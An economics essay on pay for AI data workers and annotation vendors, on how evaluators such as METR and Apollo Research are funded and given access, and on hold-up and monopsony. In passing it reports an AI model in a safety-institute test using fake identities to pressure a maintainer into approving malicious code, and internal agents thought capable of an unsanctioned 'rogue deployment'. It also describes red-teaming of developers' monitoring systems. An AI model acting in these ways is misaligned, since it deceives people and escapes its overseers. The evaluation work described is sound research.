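Pay for data work now varies widely. UCLA Anderson Review cites a letter from American legislators that gives an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. PYMNTS reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering $170 an hour for physicists, up to $120 for software engineers and up to $400 for civil rights lawyers. Advisor Perspectives reports that some people make $1,000 an hour.

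AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, lists several of Mercor's rates. A dermatologist helping to build medical software earns up to $250 an hour, a poet $150, and a social media marketer who writes video captions $45. People who labelled data for Meta through Mercor earned $21 an hour and later $16.

The most detailed figures for ordinary American data workers come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors. It found a median wage of $15 an hour.

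| Work | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text at Sama, 2021–22 | 1.32 to 2 after tax |
| Tasks on MTurk (median estimate) | 1.77 |
| Data work in the US, 2025 (survey median) | 15 |
| Labelling for Meta through Mercor, after and before a pay cut | 16 and 21 |
| Writing video captions | 45 |
| Software engineering | up to 120 |
| Poetry | 150 |
| Condensed matter physics | 170 |
| Dermatology | up to 250 |
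| Civil rights law | up to 400 |

The high rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. According to AI Productivity, Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 active contractors, or about $50 a day each. That is roughly three hours' work at $16 an hour, or less than eight minutes' work at $400 an hour. Most contractors must therefore have been earning far less per hour than the lawyers, working very few hours, or both.

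Experts seem to be a growing part of the market. They make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. Their high rates may just match what they could earn elsewhere, since a lawyer who bills clients $400 an hour would not grade a chatbot's answers for $15.

### Time that nobody pays for

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The typical respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

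The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people with complaints may well have been more likely to answer. Many respondents worked for a handful of vendors (Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize were the largest), often on Google's products. The $15 median excludes two much higher wages. The survey is good evidence that certain practices exist, but not of how common they are among data workers in general.

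One of those practices is unpaid waiting. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their own average hourly pay with unpaid waiting included, and about three quarters of those 22 believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point.

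Many also train for free. Among independent contractors who responded, 56% received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. More than half of all respondents were not paid for the tests they had to take to qualify for a job. One worker described passing a test and then getting no work. Workers who learn one project's guidelines in their own time make a small relationship-specific investment, which they lose if the project disappears.

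Workers may also go unpaid for some of the time they spend on paid tasks. Seven in ten respondents had target times for their tasks, and some interviewees said they received nothing for going over. A Telus worker might have five minutes to check a long video for rule violations. If it takes ten, he gets paid for five. At $15 an hour, he earns $1.25 for those ten minutes, an effective wage of $7.50 an hour. The hourly wage is really a piece rate, which penalizes workers for spending extra time on hard cases.

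Independent contractors face more unpaid training and waiting than employees do, because American law doesn't guarantee them a minimum wage or overtime. Their median wage in the survey was $20.50, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but only 21 contractors reported a wage. The unpaid time could offset much of the difference.

### Cancelled projects, pay cuts and secrecy

Vendors can also stop the work or change what it pays. AI Productivity reports that in late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended a Meta project that employed about 5,000 people, and that pay for labelling Meta's data fell from $21 to $16 an hour in a new project. Mercor said the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours. That would be a fair exchange for anyone who could get enough extra work. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 would need more than 39 hours at $16 to earn the same.

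*I Work in Hollywood* quotes Mercor's general answer to complaints about unstable work, which is that contractors "choose when and how much to work". Many data workers value this flexibility, though it is of little use when there are no tasks. A third of the respondents in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey had a disability, and interviewees said that working from home on their own schedule let them earn a living despite illness or while caring for family.

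Workers also risk suspension, which nearly a third of respondents had experienced, 88% of them without pay while it lasted. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, lost three months of work after an automated notice about violating guidelines. A manager eventually had the suspension lifted, and the worker concluded that there had been no real reason for it.

Workers might still be careful in the hope of a raise or a better job, but the survey suggests that this hope is often weak. Only 14% of respondents thought their employers had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing. One worker with a PhD said that pay didn't depend on how well people did and that layoffs seemed random. The threat of losing work can make people careful only if they think careful work will help them keep it.

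Secrecy makes it harder for data workers to show future employers that they have done good work. They commonly sign nondisclosure agreements, and one complained that this leaves little to put on a résumé. Some don't know what their work is for, including an MTurk worker who labelled satellite images without ever finding out how the customer would use them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want vendors to tell workers how much the client is paying for their labour. Without that figure, workers can't tell whether the vendor is keeping a third of the money or most of it.

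Workers have sometimes won higher pay without any change in how companies share revenue. In 2023, people who rated Google's search results received their first raise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union.

### Pay for safety tasks

No public wage figures seem to show whether judging dangerous answers pays worse than correcting contracts. Comparing Sama's labellers with lawyers on $400 an hour would be misleading, because they differ in country, year and qualifications as well as task. A fair test would compare people with the same skills, at the same vendor and in the same year, who worked on different tasks.

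AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey doesn't show whether vendors pay more for disturbing work, because it doesn't separately report the wages of the seven in ten respondents who had to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said that they could opt out or move to another project, while 11% said that they would lose their job if they refused to sign. Even the right to opt out may give workers little power to bargain for higher pay. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that refusing such material might leave no tasks at all.

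One vendor reportedly paid workers on some Outlier projects only if they got a model to misbehave within two hours. The hourly rate is unknown, but if it was $30, a worker who succeeded half the time would average $15 an hour, and one who succeeded a quarter of the time would average $7.50. Pay would therefore fall as the model became safer. Workers would also have reason to reuse tricks that had worked before rather than spend two hours on a new kind of attack, even though new attacks are what the developer would most want to know about.

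## How external evaluators and red-teamers are paid and given access

The Outlier workers who were paid only if a model misbehaved within two hours had a strong reason to find faults, though mostly easy ones. Some other testers draw a salary from the company whose model they test, some compete for prizes, and some refuse that company's money.

### Who pays the testers

| Testers | Source of the money | What they receive |
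|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer | Salary, often with shares |
| Security firms | The developer | Presumably a fee per project |
| Contractors from annotation vendors | The developer, through the vendor | Usually hourly pay, sometimes a payment per successful attack |
| Bounty hunters | The developer | A prize for success |
| METR | Donors and some public bodies | Donations, a small contract, free use of developers' models |
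| Apollo Research | Investors, donors and apparently customers | Investment, grants and probably fees |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | A government budget |

In the first four rows, the developer decides how much testing to buy. The evaluators in the last three rows have other sources of money, and their rules about accepting money from developers differ.

METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But developers do give it free tokens for using their models, in an amount METR describes as significant. Without these tokens, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

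METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This is a little over a tenth of Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year, and the commitments may cover several years of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces funding for another research group.

Much of METR's money has to be spent on staff. Beth Barnes of METR explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, but as a non-profit METR cannot add shares to the salary as a developer can.

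METR chooses to take no share of any model's revenue and keeps expanding, so it fits poorly with the theory that small revenue shares discourage upstream work. Doubling suppliers' share of sales would not lead METR to run more tests, because how much testing it does depends on what donors will fund and what developers will let it see.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while hiding them from people. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). This suggests that developers pay for some of the testing, although the announcement gives no prices. Investors are funding a separate team that builds tools for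 monitoring AI coding agents, and philanthropy still supports part of the research.

Apollo's new business gives it conflicting incentives. It hopes to sell its tools to companies at the frontier of AI agents, so it has a reason not to offend them, but alarming test results make monitoring tools look more necessary. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves certain board seats, currently one of three, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

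The UK's AI Security Institute has no customers or investors. In UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, told MPs that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. The institute also helps fund METR.

### Why testers should not get a percentage of sales

No external evaluator seems to receive a percentage of a model's sales, and a good reason not to offer one is that it could reward evaluators for not reporting flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester gets 1% of sales and finds a flaw that would take two weeks to fix, during which the model would lose $10 million a day in sales. Reporting the flaw would cost $140 million in sales, of which the tester would lose $1.4 million. If nobody reports it, there is a 1% chance of a scandal that would wipe out $5 billion in sales. That is an average loss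 of $50 million, of which the tester's share is $500,000, so the tester would be $900,000 better off not reporting the flaw.

The developer would also prefer not to delay. In general, let *s* be the tester's share, *D* the sales lost to the delay, *p* the chance of a scandal and *L* the sales a scandal would destroy. The tester gains from reporting the flaw only if

*s*(*pL* − *D*) > 0

The share *s* affects how much the tester cares, but not which choice is better. A tester with any positive share therefore wants to report the flaw exactly when a developer interested only in revenue would want to hear about it.

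This is a serious defect, because outside testing matters most where the developer's revenue doesn't reflect the harm a model could cause. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm to third parties, an expected loss of $200 million. With the $50 million from a possible scandal, the total expected loss is $250 million. A delay that costs $140 million would therefore benefit society as a whole, but the developer and the tester would both still release the model.

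Owning equity in the developer has much the same effect as receiving a percentage of its sales. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators count as independent only if they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Developers' own safety staff often hold equity. One proposal is to pay them entirely in cash but keep their total pay level with their colleagues', because taking the shares away without replacing their value would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs that improve a model's abilities.

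An evaluator paid a flat fee doesn't earn more when the customer's sales rise, but it may still depend on that customer for future work. A security firm that hopes for another contract next year may be reluctant to recommend delaying a release by two weeks this year. This risk is greater for a small firm with one large client than for a large firm. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator, and Accenture is so large that no single evaluation fee is likely to matter much to it.

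### The developer controls the model

An evaluator who refuses the developer's money still needs access to the developer's model. The developer decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. In Hart and Moore's yacht example, a skilled chef could earn nothing from his cooking if the owner kept him out of the galley, and an evaluator's skill similarly depends on access to the model.

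If Anthropic turned away METR, METR could offer its skills to OpenAI or Google. This protects its investment in general testing methods, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether Claude is safe, because only Anthropic can give access to Claude's training. What METR learns about one company's internal systems is also of limited use at another.

Payment and access terms have varied a lot, even for one evaluator. The table compares METR's Frontier Risk Report with *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

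| METR's work in 2026 | Access | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Could withhold non-public evidence, but had no editorial control |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
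| Review of misalignment risks (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research speed (November) | About eleven weeks at the company | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

The Mythos 5.1 evaluation shows how little an outside evaluator may be able to do in a short time. METR had ten business days to test how well the model could carry out AI research, and it ran only a few tests of its own. The rest of its evidence came mainly from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR called the assessment preliminary. This method works if the developer is honest and has investigated the right questions. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it conceded that its practices would not work against a developer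 trying to game the review.

Giving evaluators more days with a finished model might not solve the problem. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, because the trouble started much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company they are evaluating, with the same access as employees.

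Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can also be a security weakness. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry about future attacks.

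In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Six people can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

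### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a person-year in total. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

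METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

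Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish a table of what it had and had not been able to discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

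According to METR, Anthropic explained that the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster. This is believable, since a rival would probably learn something from Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress. Anthropic also let METR publish the main conclusion, which was uncomfortable for a company that had called for the industry to slow down. This suggests that the aim wasn't to hide bad news. But readers can't see the evidence, so they can't check whether every cut protected a trade secret.

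METR's access brought out details that Anthropic had left out of its public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

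Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has a point, because the worry about helping competitors is a good argument against publication but a much weaker one against showing the document to a committee in confidence.

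This case shows how control of access affects the return on an evaluator's work. METR's donors paid for months of skilled labour, and the public got a conclusion with much of its support missing. An evaluator that expects this may put less effort into evidence it can never publish. This is not hold-up in the strict sense, because METR had agreed to the redaction rights and Anthropic did not renegotiate them.

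Another episode fits the theory better. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a result, but it presumably already had a good idea of the answer, and METR had little leverage to insist. The check could have provided a rare outside view of how much a leading developer spends on safety.

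### Criticism and the next invitation

Evaluators who hope for future access may have a reason to go easy on the developer, unlike Toyota's suppliers, whose hope of future orders gave them a reason to do careful work. METR said openly that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost its role at Anthropic by criticising the company. A May review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, question framing and other problems. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and by then Anthropic had publicly promised to let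 in evaluators and named METR as an example, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing. Outsiders also can't tell how many criticisms an evaluator chose not to make.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. One objection is that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, would probably disqualify METR. During the assessment of Anthropic, one member of METR's team also discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

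Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants, which seems the hardest point to answer. The October terms, which came a month after Gyges wrote, stop Anthropic from blocking METR's risk analysis but don't oblige it to keep giving METR access. Unless a law requires access, Anthropic can let the current engagement end and not arrange another.

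### How much outside testing takes place

METR's own publications give a rough picture. In 2026 it published at least eleven pieces of work on particular developers.

| Type of work | Anthropic only | OpenAI only | Several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before a model's release | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Review of a developer's own risk report | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-week test of internal monitoring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
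| Broader assessment | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four of the eleven were reviews of documents in which Anthropic assessed its own risks. Such a review can expose a bad argument, as the one in May did, but it doesn't test a model. The two tests of internal monitoring were much closer to red-teaming. METR staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new ones both times. An employee of Redwood Research also took part in the OpenAI exercise. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities from that exercise that affected its working systems, but METR, which can report faults but has no control over the repairs, hasn't verified this.

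The joint assessment was the Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most worrying conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR reached this conclusion with donors' money, and a company seems very unlikely to pay for such a finding out of a share of sales.

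Other evaluators fill some of the gaps in the table. Apollo Research says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic may have eight entries because it let METR in more often, not because its models are more dangerous than those of Google or Meta, which appear only in the joint assessment. It also drew the most public criticism as a result, so a developer that cares mainly about its reputation might prefer to admit fewer evaluators.

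## Whether hold-up or something else explains low upstream pay

Hold-up could explain why annotation vendors and data workers get so little of the value they help to create, but low pay has several other possible causes. Hold-up can occur only if one side makes an investment specific to the relationship before the price is final, and a contract can't cover the quality of that investment. Vendors and workers invest in different things, so hold-up may affect one and not the other.

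### How specific the investments are

A vendor invests mainly in its ability to find people, check their qualifications and organise their work, and nearly all of this is reusable. Mercor began by placing Indian programmers with American start-ups and later used its recruiting system to find lawyers and doctors for model developers (周, 2026, *揭秘Mercor*). If OpenAI stopped buying, Mercor could offer the same lawyers to Google.

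Vendors can also resell finished data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises reporting by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. That figure comes from two entrepreneurs who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. A vendor with this many potential buyers is much less exposed to hold-up than the owner of a printing press with one good customer.

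Training staff in one client's guidelines is a more client-specific investment, and there are few large buyers. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers, and Google accounted for $150 million (17%) of Scale AI's $870 million revenue in 2024, according to Verdict. But relying on one buyer for 17% of sales exposes a vendor to hold-up only if its staff can't soon work for another client. If they can, losing that buyer is an ordinary business risk.

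Data workers' general skills are reusable too, but their knowledge of one project's rules and software isn't, and the time they spend learning these may be considerable compared with what they earn. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, three Outlier workers estimated their hourly pay with all unpaid work included at around $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individual estimates, not survey results.

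### When the costs become sunk

Most vendors seem to face little risk of sinking money into a project before agreeing on a price. A developer orders the work, accepts a rate and pays as the hours accumulate. 周 describes developers that ask for thousands of additional people at short notice and end projects when their needs change. Mercor can handle this because most of its workers are contractors, whom it doesn't have to pay between projects, so the loss from a cancelled project falls mainly on the workers.

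Vendors pay to produce ready-made datasets before they have a buyer, and this can be expensive. For one kind of debugging task that Mercor developed with the coding company Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs, hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and prepares chat records, monitoring tools and a model solution. If a sale falls through, the vendor cannot recover the money it has spent from that buyer, but another developer may want the task. Commissioned work is often specific to one developer, but that developer pays for it along the way. A vendor's investments therefore tend to be either sunk before the buyer pays or specific to one buyer, whereas hold-up requires both.

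Data workers come closer to meeting both conditions, because many of them learn a project's guidelines without pay and the vendor can then change the rate. A possible example is Mercor's pay cut for labelling Meta's data, from $21 to $16 an hour. The new project, Nova, was extremely similar to the old one, Musen, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. One contractor told Business Insider that Musen workers had kept hearing that the client was happy and that the project would run until the end of the year. Foody later said that Mercor's hiring and onboarding materials had described Musen as temporary, and a company spokesperson called the press reports inaccurate.

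Such a pay cut could amount to hold-up, as an example with invented numbers shows. A worker who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere spends ten unpaid hours learning the guidelines, at a cost of $150. At $21 an hour, the worker earns $6 more than elsewhere and recovers the $150 after 25 hours. If the rate drops to $16 once the worker has learned the guidelines, the worker will stay because the job still pays $1 more than the alternative, but recovering the $150 now takes 150 hours. A worker who foresaw the cut and expected only 100 hours of work would never have learned the guidelines.

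The same cut could have a simpler explanation, that plenty of people were willing to do the work for $16. We could tell by checking whether Nova attracted newcomers at that rate. They had no earlier training for Mercor to exploit, so hold-up couldn't explain why they accepted. Nobody seems to have reported how many newcomers there were, but $16 was the project's opening rate, not a special offer to people from Musen, which slightly favours the simpler explanation.

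### How much of the quality a contract can cover

A contract can specify a fair amount about data work. On some Mercor projects, a writer creates each task and a reviewer then approves it, returns it for changes or discards it. Buyers can also measure the data's effect on a model. Mercor reported that its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that the model's score on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. A developer could pay its data supplier according to such a score if both trusted whoever ran the test.

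Careful judgement about refusals is much harder to test for. Suppose a batch of 10,000 labels includes 20 about a rare kind of poisoning request, and a careless worker gets half of those wrong. The batch's error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the developer may not discover the problem until a customer makes such a request.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares datasets to used cars, whose quality buyers can't observe. Data is harder to inspect, because a vendor that shows a developer enough labels to prove their quality has given away some of the product, which the developer can use without buying the rest.

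Hart and Moore's theory assumes that the buyer can see poor quality but can't prove it to a judge. If the buyer can't see it either, careful labels fetch the same price as careless ones, and a stronger bargaining position won't help. For labels on rare and dangerous requests, the buyer's inability to see quality may be a more serious problem than hold-up.

### Meta buys nearly half of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes the stake as non-voting and puts Scale's implied value at more than $29 billion. Scale also labelled data for Meta's rivals Google and OpenAI, which worried after the deal that Meta would learn what they were working on.

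Google, Scale's largest customer, had set aside $200 million for human-annotated data from Scale in 2025, but it planned to leave and began talks with Scale's competitors. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, at first said OpenAI would stay and stressed the value of having a variety of vendors (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Days later, OpenAI said it was phasing Scale out. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI had already been winding down the relationship because it needed more specialised expertise. Meta's purchase therefore can't fully explain OpenAI's departure.

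Scale soon cut 14% of its staff and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo quoted by OODA Loop, the new chief executive, Jason Droege, mainly blamed earlier over-hiring but also mentioned "shifts in market demand". Scale still took in almost $1 billion in 2025, more than the year before, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Droege had moved investment away from labelling and towards building AI applications for large companies and government agencies. The 2025 total includes the months before the deal and doesn't separate out labelling, so it can't show how badly the labelling business suffered.

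Data workers had the least protection. Google could take its $200 million elsewhere, and the deal roughly doubled Scale's value from $13.8 billion. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* draws on interviews with five current and former contractors, who complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and dwindling work.

Google left Scale over secrecy, not price, and none of this was hold-up by Scale's customers. In a hold-up, Google would have stayed and demanded a discount because Scale had nowhere else to use what it had built for Google. The episode shows that buying a supplier can drive away its other customers, a drawback that the theory of ownership doesn't cover.

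The purchase also did not guarantee Meta good data. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale's work substandard and turned to Mercor and Surge AI. Grossman and Hart pointed out that a client who buys a law firm may get no better service from its lawyers, and Meta seems to have had a similar experience with Scale.

### Meta pauses its work with Mercor

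In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular open-source software library. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor, one of thousands of victims, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the hackers may also have obtained information about how leading AI developers train their models.

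Meta suspended its projects with Mercor, which left some contractors unable to log hours. OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether any of its training data had leaked, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach.

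Even so, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was far above its total for 2025, and by July the company was in talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation. So it evidently didn't depend on Meta the way the printing press owner depended on one publisher. But the contractors on Meta's projects earned nothing from those projects during the pause.

Demand for expert data was growing quickly during both episodes, which made it easier for vendors to replace a lost customer. If several developers cut their spending at once, vendors might prove much more dependent on each of them.

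### Whether a vendor can hold up a developer

A data vendor might hold up a model developer, as Fisher Body held up General Motors. 周 argues that this is starting to happen because competing models are now so alike that exclusive training data nearly determines which is best, and cites the vendors' rising revenue and valuations as proof of their power. But a popular supplier's revenue rises whether or not its customers can switch to another.

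Developers can avoid depending on any one labelling vendor, and they do spread orders among vendors and build their own data teams. Mercor also offers an arrangement in which the customer keeps control of the data, uses its own platform and can work directly with the experts. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, considers labelling firms "not absolutely crucial" and notes that customers have sometimes cut their spending.

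A developer is more vulnerable to leaks than to price demands. A vendor can tell from a developer's orders which skills it is trying to improve, and the developer can't take that knowledge back when it leaves the vendor. A vendor that exploited this knowledge would probably lose its other customers, so reputation provides some protection, though less against hackers or a competitor that buys a half stake in the vendor. Some projects have code names that hide the final client from contractors, which limits what any one contractor can reveal.

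### Workers who have few alternatives

Monopsony is a buyer's power to pay less than the work is worth because sellers have few good alternatives. Suppose an hour of work is worth *p* to an employer that pays everyone the same wage *w* and gets *L*(*w*) hours of work. Its profit is

(*p* − *w*)*L*(*w*)

and the wage that maximises this profit satisfies

*w*/*p* = *η*/(1 + *η*)

where *η* is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which hours rise when the wage rises by 1%. If *η* is 9, workers get 90% of what their work is worth. If it is 0.14, they get about 12%.

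In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) estimated how pay affects the speed at which workers take tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used data on about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. After adjusting for differences between tasks with machine learning, they found that batches paying 10% more filled only about 0.8% faster.

They also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 people were offered three, four or five cents to judge whether a product review was positive. Of the 600 offered three cents, 357 accepted, compared with 371 of the 600 offered five. In another, 68 of 131 people agreed to brainstorm uses for a brick without pay, while 82 of 118 agreed to do it for 25 cents. The average elasticity across the experiments, giving more weight to more precise results, was 0.14.

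Dube and colleagues conclude that workers get less than 20% of what their work is worth if employers use their power fully, but they may not. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) finds evidence that many employers don't set exactly the most profitable wage. The elasticity estimate of 0.14 also comes from tasks that mostly paid cents. A person who ignores two extra cents might respond strongly to an extra $50 an hour, so it would be rash to apply that estimate to Mercor's lawyers.

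The result still matters because Mechanical Turk had many employers and anyone could browse their tasks, so having many vendors doesn't rule out monopsony. Dube and colleagues suspect that employers get their power from workers' differing tastes and the difficulty of comparing what tasks pay per hour. Unpaid waiting and onboarding probably make that comparison even harder on today's platforms.

Monopsony also reduces how much work employers buy. With an elasticity of 0.1, an employer with 100 workers at $10 an hour would have to raise pay to $11 to attract one more. The additional worker effectively costs $111 an hour, because the other 100 also get a dollar more. An employer might therefore do without someone whose work is worth $50 an hour, which would result in too few labels even if every worker was careful.

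An experiment could help separate monopsony from hold-up. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* describes the cleanest test as varying wages at random and watching how many workers leave. A vendor could randomly assign newcomers and trained workers to be paid either $16 or $18. In a competitive market, many of those paid $16 would leave for other work. If only trained workers stayed at $16, hold-up over the training they had already completed would be a likely reason. If newcomers were just as willing to accept $16, monopsony would be more likely.

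### Buyers who know more than sellers

A developer may also pay little because it knows what the data is worth and the seller doesn't. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models this situation for existing datasets used in pretraining, the first round of a model's training. The developer can find out a dataset's quality by training small models on samples, while the seller has only a rough idea of it.

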